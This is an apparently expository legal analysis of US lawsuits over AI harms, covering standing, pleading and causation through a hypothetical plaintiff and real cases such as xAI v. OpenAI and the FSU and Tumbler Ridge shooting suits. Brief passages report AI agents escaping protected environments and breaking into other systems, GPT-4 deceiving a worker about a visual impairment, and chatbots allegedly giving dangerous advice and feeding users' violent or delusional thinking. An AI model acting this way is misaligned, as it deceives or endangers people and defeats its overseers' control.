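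Hunt may have made standing harder to establish by suing in federal court. He cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that, he said, recognize the standing of people with technical expertise and a long involvement in public issues. A state judge could have applied those decisions, but the federal judge could not, because Article III sets a stricter test.

Governments can also fail this test. The United States sued Hawaii to stop it from bringing a climate case against energy companies, arguing that the case would raise energy costs nationwide and interfere with foreign policy. A federal judge held that the United States had not met the injury, causation or redressability requirements, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026). Its allegations of harm to federal sovereignty, energy policy and commerce were "legal conclusions",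 which a judge does not have to assume are true.

### Suing over a catastrophe that has not happened

A more careful plaintiff could do better than Hunt did. Suppose Marsh forgets about her stroke and sues one developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. She alleges that its next model might cause a disaster that kills her, and she asks a federal judge to stop the company from training it. To have standing, she needs to argue that:

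1. the risk is substantial;
2. it is a risk to her, even though everyone shares it;
3. this developer causes it;
4. an order against this developer would reduce it.

To show that the risk is large, Marsh could quote the 2023 statement, signed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman among many others, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She could add the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents escaped from protected environments and broke into other organizations' systems. The developer would cite *Clapper* and answer that Marsh would die only if the company built a much more capable model, the model acted against its developers' intentions, their safeguards failed, nobody stopped it in time, and the resulting disaster reached Toledo. A judge could easily call this chain of events speculative.

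Marsh's best reply is that a risk can be large even when it depends on a long chain of events. If each of those five steps has a 50% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. That is a small chance of having a phone call intercepted but a very large chance of being killed. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted similar reasoning in a 1996 case about forest fires, saying that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability a plaintiff needs to show.

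The D.C. Circuit went further in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, was challenging a rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule increased each member's lifetime chance of skin cancer only very slightly. But the group had so many members that some of them would probably get cancer because of the rule, and the court held that this was enough. (The group then lost on other grounds.)

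This precedent is less useful to Marsh than it looks, even if she recruits a large organization to sue with her. If each of a group's million members faces a separate 1 in 100,000 chance of cancer, ten of them will get it on average, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 22,000. If the same million people instead face a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI disaster that would kill them all, the expected number of deaths is far higher, at 1,000, but the chance that nobody in the group dies is 99.9%. Adding members makes it more likely that at least one will get cancer, but it doesn't make the AI disaster more likely, because the disaster would kill either all of them or none.

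The D.C. Circuit has also become more cautious. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a dispute over tire-pressure monitors, it required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. The skin cancer estimates came from scientific models of how ozone loss affects people, but nobody has an equally well-tested model of AI disasters, and expert estimates differ enormously. Marsh's 3% is calculated from guesses. A judge must accept the facts she alleges, but that rule doesn't extend to predictions.

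The developer would next argue that Marsh has a generalized grievance, since the disaster would threaten her no more than anyone else. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that doctors who did not prescribe an abortion drug lacked standing to challenge its approval, and said that standing keeps out "concerned bystanders". But the disaster Marsh fears would kill her too, and the Court explained in *Spokeo* that each victim of a mass accident suffers a particular injury, even when many people are hurt. Hunt lost on this point largely because he wrote about Hawaii's economy and culture and hardly at all about himself. The judge also faulted him for not showing that the risks would affect him differently from other residents, which seems to require more than *Spokeo* does. Marsh is more likely to win this step than the other three in her argument.

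She would have more trouble showing that this developer causes the risk. The disaster might come from a rival's model, or from a criminal who misuses one. Marsh would cite *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the state sued the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. American cars produce only part of the world's emissions, but the Supreme Court held that contributing to the harm was enough.

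The developer has two good answers to this. First, Massachusetts was a state that owned coastline threatened by rising seas, and the Court said that states deserve special consideration. When private environmental groups sued over emissions from five oil refineries in Washington State, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held in 2013 that the refineries' effect on the climate was too small to trace. Second, greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so every ton contributes a little to the same warming. An AI disaster might come from a single system, and one developer would then have caused all of it and the others perhaps nothing. Marsh can reply that each developer adds to the probability of a disaster, and that each one's progress pushes the others to hurry. Both claims are plausible, but the second depends on how competitors choose to behave, and courts are wary of tracing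 an injury through other people's choices.

### If a judge stops one developer out of five

Marsh has the same difficulty showing that an order would help. *Massachusetts v. EPA* is useful to her because the Court accepted a remedy that would only slow global warming. But the judge in *Hunt* distinguished that case, reasoning that Congress had specifically authorized that type of challenge, which relaxed the usual demands for immediacy and redress. Neither Hunt nor Marsh has such a statute to rely on, so Marsh would have to show that stopping one company would probably make her safer.

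Suppose five companies are developing frontier AI, and each has a 1% chance over the next decade of causing a disaster that kills Marsh. If these chances are independent, her total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If a judge halts one company and the other four carry on exactly as before, her risk falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The order removes about a fifth of the danger, which is a real benefit even though most of it remains.

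The other four companies probably would not carry on exactly as before. The halted company's customers, engineers and investors would go elsewhere, and its rivals might take more risks with the extra money and staff. The result also depends on which company the judge halts.

| What happens | Marsh's risk before the order | Her risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| The four rivals carry on as before, at 1% each | 4.9% | 3.9% |
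| They take over most of the work, and each one's risk rises to 1.2% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| They take over all of it, and each one's risk rises to 1.25% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| The halted company was the most careful (0.2%), and each rival's risk rises from 1.2% to 1.3% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| The halted company was far ahead (4%), and the rivals stay at 0.25% each | 5.0% | 1.0% |

The objection that defeated Hunt is correct if rivals can easily replace the halted company. The order then achieves nothing, and halting the most careful developer could even leave Marsh worse off. But the objection is badly wrong if one company is years ahead of the rest, because halting it removes most of the danger. Marsh would do best to sue the leader and allege specific reasons why nobody else could catch up soon, such as a shortage of chips.

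Hunt's request would have done little about catastrophic risk under any of these assumptions. He asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii, but the company could still have trained new models on the mainland. A ban in one state might protect its residents from bad advice or lost jobs, but a disaster serious enough to kill people on the mainland would probably reach Hawaii too.

Suing all five companies would solve most of the substitution problem, except for developers abroad whom no American court can reach. The four advocacy groups that sued in San Francisco in November 2026 named five companies. They also sued in state court, where California's standing rules apply instead of Article III.

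## Pleading: what a complaint must say before evidence is gathered

A plaintiff with standing can still lose on a Rule 12(b)(6) motion because her complaint contains too few facts or obscures them with too much other material. Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a "short and plain statement" of why the law entitles her to a remedy. For fifty years, federal judges read this requirement generously under *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), which let a complaint survive unless it was clear that no set of facts could support the claim. The Supreme Court abandoned that approach in two cases that didn't involve AI.

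### The two steps

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They relied mainly on the fact that the companies had stayed out. The Supreme Court reasoned that each company might have decided on its own that expanding wasn't worth the money. It held that a complaint must make liability plausible, and that alleging behavior which fits an innocent explanation just as well is not enough.

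*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) extended this standard to all federal civil cases and turned it into a procedure. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man arrested in the United States after the September 11 attacks, sued Attorney General John Ashcroft and FBI director Robert Mueller. He alleged that they had approved his harsh detention because of his race and religion. The Court told judges to:

1. set aside every allegation that merely states a conclusion;
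2. assume that the remaining facts are true, and ask whether they make liability plausible.

At the first step, the Court set aside Iqbal's allegation that the two officials knew of the discrimination and agreed to it. At the second, it thought a lawful search for terrorists was a more likely explanation for the arrests he described. David Souter, who had also written *Twombly*, wrote for the four dissenting justices that the majority had treated factual allegations as conclusions. Trial judges will also disagree about what counts as a conclusion, since even the standard's author disagreed with the majority.

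"Plausible" means more than possible, but a plaintiff doesn't have to show that her version is probable. A judge accepts the facts she alleges as true but can ignore a bare assertion, such as a sentence from Ellen Marsh saying only that Parley Inc. knew its chatbot gave dangerous advice. Marsh has to add facts from which a reader could infer that the company knew.

### One paragraph, written twice

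Suppose the central paragraph of Marsh's complaint reads:

> Parley Inc. recklessly released a dangerous and defective chatbot. It knew that the chatbot gave false medical advice and put profit ahead of safety. As a direct result of this negligence, Marsh and millions of other Americans have suffered or will suffer serious harm.

"Recklessly", "defective", "negligence" and "direct result" are legal conclusions, so the court disregards them at the first step. It also disregards the claim that the company knew, since nothing supports it. The remaining allegations are that Parley Inc. released a chatbot and that some people, including Marsh, came to harm. That could be true of any chatbot, including one from a very careful company, so the paragraph fails at the second step even if every word of it is true.

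Her lawyer tries again:

> On March 3, Marsh asked the chatbot Parley whether she could stop taking the blood thinner her doctor had prescribed. Parley replied that she could safely stop that day (Exhibit A). She stopped, and had a stroke on March 24. In January, Parley Inc. had published test results in which the chatbot gave unsafe answers to 9% of questions about blood thinners. The company released the chatbot two weeks later with no warning about medicines.

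This time the judge has nothing to remove. The complaint no longer uses the word "knew," but the judge can infer knowledge from the published test results. The company may have good answers, such as that 9% was better than any competitor managed or that Marsh would have had the stroke anyway. Those arguments belong in later stages because they don't make her version implausible.

The second version also leaves out the millions of other Americans. Marsh knows what happened to her, but not how many people asked about blood thinners, what Parley told them or what they did next. Adding victims makes a complaint harder to plead, because the plaintiff probably can't say what happened to each of them.

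### The privacy suits against OpenAI and Google

In June 2023, sixteen anonymous plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California federal court. They alleged that OpenAI had built its products on personal information taken from hundreds of millions of internet users without their consent. Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) made 15 legal claims in 157 pages. It began with Stephen Hawking's warning that creating AI could be the last event in the history of civilization, then cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad.

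The plaintiffs dropped this suit in September but kept the right to refile, according to Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023). Ten days before the dismissal, another firm, Morgan & Morgan, had filed a close copy on behalf of two plaintiffs identified as A.T. and J.H. Its *Class Action Complaint* (2023) omitted four of the claims but kept the reference to Hawking. About twenty pages covered the dangers of AI, including malware and autonomous weapons, and the first legal claim did not appear until page 75.

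The plaintiffs later replaced this 121-page complaint with one of 204 pages, which Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed in a two-page order in May 2024. He wrote that the distracting material made it "nearly impossible to determine the adequacy of the plaintiffs' legal claims" (Brittain, 2024, *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*). His example was more than three pages about copyright in a suit with no copyright claim. The case, by then named *Cousart v. OpenAI*, is the source of the "town hall meeting" remark that the judge in *Hunt* quoted a year later.

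Chhabria objected that the complaint was neither short nor plain. He did not apply the two steps of *Iqbal* because he could not identify the claims clearly enough to test them. In a 2008 case involving a well-organized 68-page complaint, the Ninth Circuit had held that length alone is no reason to dismiss. The digressions therefore probably hurt these plaintiffs more than the page count did. *Twombly* may have contributed to both, since a lawyer who fears pleading too few facts will be tempted to include everything. Complaints are also public documents, and Hawking is more newsworthy than a wiretapping statute.

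Chhabria allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, and their lawyer Ryan Clarkson promised to do so "with the requested precision and brevity". They never filed an amended complaint, according to Covington (2025), the law firm that defended Microsoft. The case produced no ruling on whether training a chatbot on people's personal data violates their privacy.

Clarkson's firm had also sued Google over its chatbot Bard in July 2023. Akin's *Class Action Suit Challenges Google Data Scraping and AI Use* (2023) put the alleged damages at nearly $5 billion. The lead plaintiff, first identified as J.L., was the author Jill Leovy, and this suit did include a copyright claim, as Knowing Machines' *J.L. v. Alphabet* notes. Two weeks after Chhabria's order, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the Google complaint as well (Konnath, 2024, *Google Gets Tweaked AI Data-Scraping Complaint Axed*).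 She gave almost no reasons of her own. Her order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge grants Google's motion to dismiss complaint of Jill Leovy*, cites Chhabria's concerns and the overlap in plaintiffs, lawyers and claims between the two cases.

The Google case survived by becoming narrower. It merged with a suit by visual artists, and by February 2026 the plaintiffs said it rested on a single claim, that Google had copied their books and images without permission (Miller, 2026, *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*). Even then, the judge required them to connect each AI model to each plaintiff's work. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Judge Eumi Lee let some of the infringement claims proceed but dismissed those about ten other models because the plaintiffs had not linked their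 works to those models.

Authors who sued other AI companies had a similar experience. NYU's *Court Dismisses Most Claims in Authors' Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes judges dismissing one secondary claim after another, and the authors suing Meta chose to keep only their central claim of copying. In April 2026 a judge found authors' complaint against the software company Databricks sufficient and refused to dismiss their training claims (Weld, 2026, *Judge Lets AI Copyright Claims Against Databricks Proceed*).

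### xAI v. OpenAI

Careful lawyers and a narrow claim are not always enough to pass the test. xAI failed it twice, even with several large law firms and a claim about particular files.

xAI sued in September 2025 after eight of its engineers and executives left in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI. It alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had copied its source code onto personal devices or accounts while discussing jobs with the same OpenAI recruiter over an encrypted messaging app. Judge Rita Lin accepted all this and still dismissed the complaint in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", she wrote, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). xAI might have a case against a couple of its former employees, but it had sued only their new employer.

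xAI had also made its own case harder. Early on, it obtained a court order that kept Li from starting work at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. This was a sensible way to protect the code. But as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out, it left xAI unable to argue that OpenAI had used anything Li took, because he never worked there.

The rewritten complaint therefore focused on Li's job interview. OpenAI had asked him to present a past project, and his slides allegedly contained details of how xAI trained its model Grok 4. The first slide included the words "confidential material". Lin would have had to make three inferences to conclude that OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing trade secrets. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she found an obvious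 alternative to each inference.

| What xAI wanted the judge to infer | The alternative |
|---|---|
| Li showed the first slide or read its label aloud | He used the slides as notes and never mentioned the label |
| The engineers understood "confidential" to mean confidential to xAI | They thought it referred to Li's agreement to keep OpenAI's hiring process secret |
| They could tell that the information was a trade secret | They thought it was merely sensitive |

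Lin relied on a demanding version of the test, from a 2013 Ninth Circuit decision, which requires a plaintiff in this position to offer facts "tending to exclude" the innocent explanation. In 2011 the same court had said that a complaint survives if both sides' explanations are plausible. A judge who started from the 2011 decision could have reached the opposite result on what OpenAI knew. xAI would probably have lost anyway, because Lin also held that receiving a secret without doing anything to obtain it does not violate the federal trade-secrets statute.

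### Facts that only the developer has

At the first hearing, xAI's lawyers argued that they could not get evidence of OpenAI's role until discovery. This is the standard objection to *Twombly* and *Iqbal*: a plaintiff needs internal documents to write a good complaint but can't get them without one. As a result, someone whom a company wronged in secret may never be able to prove it, even if the company would have had to answer for the same conduct done openly.

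AI makes the problem worse. A company can discover that its customer list was stolen when a rival starts calling the customers. Sarah Tishler, the trade-secrets lawyer who wrote the Beck Reed Riden analysis, observes that a stolen training method leaves no such trace in a finished model. She also notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they don't fully understand how their systems work. She finds that judges have so far not lowered the pleading standard to make up for this.

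Lin answered that xAI should have investigated before it sued, and in March she refused to pause the case for six months while it looked for more evidence (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026). This seems fair to xAI up to a point. Among other things, Lin objected that she couldn't tell how detailed the slides were, and xAI had not filed a copy even though one of its own engineers had reviewed them. But xAI could not have found out what OpenAI's interviewers said to each other afterwards, however long it investigated. An ordinary chatbot user has no engineers to help her investigate and no logs except her own.

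Rule 11 allows a plaintiff's lawyer to allege facts that will probably have support after discovery, if the complaint identifies them as such. The Second and Ninth Circuits also allow allegations "on information and belief" when the defendant alone holds the facts. The Florida Attorney General used that phrase in a state-court complaint when alleging that OpenAI makes millions of dollars. A plaintiff who uses it must still explain why she believes what she alleges.

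A plaintiff can sometimes find support for her claim by examining the product from outside. Tishler gives the example of a software company whose case survived because a rival's program contained the same odd bugs as its own. In another case, a start-up demonstrated advanced self-driving technology ten weeks after a competitor's employee had left, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The judge was deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction, which requires more than a good complaint. The Intercept's data scientist got ChatGPT to reproduce passages from the publication's articles. Marsh has the simplest evidence, a log of the conversation.

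Developers also publish more about their systems than most manufacturers do. A system card, the report that accompanies a new model, describes the model's tests and known risks. Marsh's second paragraph relied on one. Plaintiffs can also use incident reports, as the four groups that sued in San Francisco in November 2026 did at the start of their complaint. Whistleblowers can supply documents that a company would rather not publish. After Frances Haugen copied thousands of internal Facebook documents in 2021, families and states quoted them in complaints about social media's effects on children.

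This reply to the objection is good but incomplete, because the public facts have to be about the plaintiff's claim. The A.T. complaint cited a test by OpenAI in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve an anti-bot puzzle by claiming to have a visual impairment. That is worrying, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI took anyone's data. Companies also choose most of what goes into a system card. If Parley Inc. had never published the 9% figure, Marsh could only have asserted that it "knew". A company whose safety reports are quoted against it may also test or publish less.

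The other reply comes from *Twombly*, where the Court worried that the cost of discovery would push defendants to settle even weak cases. If Parley Inc. had to spend $5 million searching its records, it would save money by paying $2 million to settle a claim with no merit. For most lawsuits this fear looks exaggerated. In a 2009 Federal Judicial Center survey of lawyers about recently closed federal cases that had involved discovery, the median defendant had spent about $20,000 on the whole case. But one in twenty had spent $300,000 or more, and a class action over the training data of a large AI model would be among the expensive cases.

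A judge could also reduce the cost by letting Marsh see only the company's tests on blood thinners before deciding whether her claim is plausible. The majority in *Iqbal* rejected this idea and said that the promise of limited discovery cannot save an inadequate complaint. It had senior officials and national security in mind, so its reasoning is less persuasive when the request is for one folder of test results. The reasoning is much more persuasive for a 204-page complaint, because a judge cannot limit discovery to the relevant documents without knowing what the claims are.

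### State courts

States are split on whether to follow the plausibility standard of *Twombly* and *Iqbal*. Massachusetts and Colorado adopted it, while the supreme courts of Washington, Tennessee and Hawaii rejected it. Hawaii's ruling came in 2018, so Tamlyn Hunt gave up an easier pleading rule as well as an easier standing rule when he sued OpenAI in federal court.

A complaint in California must state the essential facts behind each claim, which is more detail than the old federal rule required. The judge accepts those facts however improbable they seem, and does not weigh them against an innocent explanation. California courts accept less detail when the defendant knows more about the facts than the plaintiff does, which partly answers the information-gap objection. Marsh's first paragraph would probably fail in California too, because it consists almost entirely of conclusions.

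Federal pleading rules apply once a defendant removes a case to federal court, so if Parley Inc. removes a class action by Marsh, she will still have to support her claim about millions of other Americans under *Iqbal*.

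## Causation: linking one company's system to one person's harm

Ellen Marsh's rewritten complaint alleges that she followed the chatbot's advice and had a stroke three weeks later. To win damages for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, she must also show that Parley Inc.'s conduct caused the stroke. A judge can rule early on some parts of the causation question, while others usually go to a jury.

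### Duty, but-for cause and proximate cause

A negligence claim generally needs a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a close enough legal connection to the injury, and damages (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, 2026).

The duty question is whether the law required Parley Inc. to be careful for the sake of someone like Marsh. Judges treat this as a question of law, so they can decide it on a motion to dismiss, and a company that wins at that stage avoids discovery. A company whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm usually owes reasonable care to the people it might hurt. But it usually has no duty to protect them from someone else's crime, or warn them about it, unless it has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court found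 such a relationship between a psychotherapist and a patient. If the patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. Parley Inc. might argue that Marsh was about to stop her pills anyway because of the side effects, or that she would have had the stroke even if she had kept taking them. The Florida pastor who sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's health advice faces the same two problems. He must show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor sooner, and that the doctor could have prevented his embolism. Juries usually decide such questions after hearing medical experts.

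Proximate cause limits how far liability extends. Suppose Marsh's brother is driving to Toledo to visit her in the hospital when he stops at a gas station and is struck by lightning. He would have been at home without the chatbot's advice, but no court would make Parley Inc. pay for his injuries, because they have nothing to do with the danger of bad medical advice. Proximate cause, too, is normally a question for the jury, although a judge can decide it if reasonable people could reach only one answer.

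Marsh's claim about her own harm should survive a motion to dismiss on causation, because she only has to allege a plausible connection. Her claim about the nation's health is more likely to be dismissed, because it depends on the choices of millions of strangers, and a judge could rule from the complaint alone that the harm is too remote.

### When a product causes a third of the cases

Statistics can show that a product is making people ill without helping any of them win. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people develop a certain illness each year, and that among otherwise similar people who use a certain chatbot the figure is 15. If the chatbot explains the difference, it causes 5 of those 15 cases. With no other evidence, the probability that it caused any particular user's illness is

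(15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3.

The more-likely-than-not test requires a probability above 50% that the chatbot caused the user's harm, so all 15 users lose their lawsuits. If the chatbot has 20 million users, it causes 1,000 extra cases a year and its maker pays for none of them.

| Cases per 100,000 non-users | Cases per 100,000 users | Share of users' cases that the product causes | What each ill user can recover |
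|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 33% | Nothing |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | Nothing |
| 10 | 25 | 60% | Full damages |

The result reverses once the product more than doubles the risk. The Ninth Circuit used this threshold in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about a morning-sickness drug and birth defects. The threshold can also be unfair to companies. In the last row of the table, all 25 users can collect, although 10 would have become ill without the product.

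Evidence about an individual can change the estimated probability that a product caused her harm. A person with a log in which a chatbot told her to stop a medicine doesn't have to rely on the average user's risk, but someone whose health suffered because two years of late-night chatting cost her sleep may have little other evidence. The subtler a product's effect, the more likely its victims are to depend on an average risk that is too low to show the product probably caused their harm.

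The calculation also assumes that the product never prevents the illness, which is doubtful for a chatbot. The same system may talk one user into a bad medical decision and another out of one. Suppose it prevents 4 of the original 10 cases and causes 9 new ones. The total is still 15, but the chatbot now causes 9 of them, or 60%, and each plaintiff ought to win. Nobody can tell from the total alone whether this has happened or whether the chatbot prevented no cases.

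Courts could award each victim damages in proportion to the probability that the company caused the illness. American courts have done something like this in medical malpractice. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had allegedly cut a man's chance of surviving lung cancer from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died either way, but the Washington Supreme Court let the case go to a jury. If courts did this for the chatbot, each of the 15 users would receive a third of her damages, and the company would pay the equivalent of five full awards, the right total for the five people it made ill. But those five would get too little, and the other ten would get money for an illness the company did not cause. Courts have rarely extended the idea beyond medicine. The European Union's new product-liability rules go further and let judges presume causation in some complex cases.

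### Market-share liability

Judith Sindell, the plaintiff in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), developed a tumor as an adult. Her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, many from an identical formula, and by then Sindell could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold, each would owe damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made her mother's pills. A company with 20% of the market would pay 20% of her damages. Over many such cases, each company would pay for roughly as much harm as it had caused.

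Market-share liability fits most AI cases poorly. Sindell's difficulty was finding out who had made the drug. A chatbot user nearly always knows which company's product she used but struggles to show that it caused her injury, and market shares don't help her prove that. AI systems also differ in their safeguards, so a careful developer with 20% of the users might cause 2% of the harm. New York's highest court relied partly on this kind of difference in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), when it refused to divide liability for gun violence among manufacturers by market share.

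The theory might work better for a victim who knows that AI was involved but can't identify the system. Suppose a scammer clones a woman's voice with one of several freely downloadable models, then calls her father and steals his savings. The father has much the same problem as Sindell. But nobody keeps reliable records of who uses downloadable models, so a court would have to guess each developer's market share. The scammer's crime would also still be an intervening step between the developers' conduct and the loss.

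### Suicide and crime as intervening acts

If someone's deliberate choice follows the defendant's carelessness and leads to the injury, the defendant can argue that the choice was a superseding cause, which cuts off liability for the earlier carelessness. Courts traditionally treated suicide this way, except when the defendant had custody of the person, as a jail does, or had caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. The allegations in the self-harm suits against OpenAI are close to the second exception, since the families say that ChatGPT worsened the users' state of mind. A judge let *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her son's suicide, go forward before the companies settled it, according to *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026).

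A third person's crime is also usually a superseding cause, which relieves the defendant of liability, unless the defendant should have foreseen it. A landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries can still be liable for the next one, because the risk of burglary is what made ignoring the lock careless. In chatbot cases, much depends on how specifically the company must have foreseen the crime. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be almost certain that some of them will commit murder but may have no idea which ones.

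The Supreme Court considered a related question in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of Nawras Alassaf, who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to terrorists. The family alleged that the companies knew the Islamic State was recruiting on their platforms and did too little to remove the group. The Court unanimously ordered the case dismissed. It said aiding a wrong requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation", and that the companies had treated the group like any other user. The family had not alleged that the attackers used any of the platforms to plan the attack.

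*Taamneh* is about knowingly helping a wrongdoer, so it does not settle negligence claims, which don't require knowledge. It still helps AI companies because the Court doubted that a communications provider has a duty to cut off customers who misuse its service. But the facts of a chatbot case can be much worse for the defendant, because a chatbot writes its own answers and a user may ask it about a particular attack.

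### The Florida State University suit

In April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner. In May 2026 Chabba's family sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about guns, ammunition, and the time and place that would produce the most victims, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

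This is the link to a particular attack that was missing in *Taamneh*. But the family also has to show that the attack would not have happened, or would have done less harm, without ChatGPT. OpenAI said publicly that the chatbot gave factual answers available "broadly across public sources on the internet". If that is true, a determined attacker might have found the same facts with a search engine, in which case ChatGPT's information was not a but-for cause.

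The family's argument that ChatGPT influenced Ikner's thinking is stronger than its argument that ChatGPT gave him information. As Brown reports, the complaint alleges that over several months ChatGPT endorsed Ikner's view that he was sane and rational, and helped convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change. A list of search results would not have done that. But it would be hard to prove that he would have stayed home without those conversations. Ikner is the best witness on that question, and he can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him.

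The complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, alleges a "direct causal connection" between OpenAI's breach of duty and the injuries. Under *Iqbal*, the judge will ignore that phrase as a conclusion and look at the conversations. CyberScoop also quotes its allegation that Ikner's questions, taken together, gave reason to fear a plan to cause harm, potentially at the university. That allegation is much more specific than general knowledge that some users are violent.

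OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. When the suit was announced, Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, said that "OpenAI knew this would happen" because it had happened before. Joshi is describing foresight about users in general, while OpenAI's argument is about this particular user.

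Florida law may favor her at the early stage. Since *McCain v. Florida Power*, a 1992 decision about an electric utility, Florida judges deciding whether a defendant owed a duty have asked only whether its conduct created a foreseeable zone of risk, and have generally left the details of the particular injury to the jury. The lack of a duty to warn also answers only part of the family's claims, which concern what ChatGPT told the gunman as well as what OpenAI failed to tell the police.

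The motion appeared undecided in early December 2026. Joshi has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The state of Florida has also sued OpenAI, accusing it of aiding and abetting mass shooters. A federal judge sent that case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

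### Tumbler Ridge and other violence suits

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. Unlike the Florida suits, the suits over this attack involve a user OpenAI's staff already knew about. In June 2025 the company flagged and banned her account after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed calling the police and decided against it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). She later opened another account.

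Teachers, students and a principal sued in California in September, alleging that OpenAI had made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia has also sued.

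OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits on two grounds. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. If the judge agrees, the California suits could end without any ruling on what OpenAI should have done. OpenAI also argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes. That argument became public on December 7.

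OpenAI is right that *Tarasoff* does not fit neatly. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge threats, and must act only if the patient threatens someone identifiable. A duty to report could also lead companies to report many harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and a filter catches 99% of the attackers but wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. The company would report 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, including novelists and worried parents.

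That is a good argument against automatic reporting, but it is weaker when employees have already read and discussed the account. At that point, a warning would have placed very little burden on OpenAI. A judge could recognize a narrow duty for such cases without requiring the company to report every flagged user.

Even then, the plaintiffs would have to show that a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting about eight months later. The police would have had to take the report seriously, find enough to act on and keep her away from guns. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers could matter to a jury deciding whether the company was careful, although one dangerous answer could outweigh many refusals. They have little to do with whether the company had a duty to call the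 police.

Other suits allege that ChatGPT fed the attacker's delusions about the victim. The estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025 after her son killed her and himself. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that her blinking printer was a surveillance device. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT drew up a "personalized plan" for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband. In both cases the alleged delusion concerned the eventual target, which makes the harm easier to foresee than an attack on strangers.

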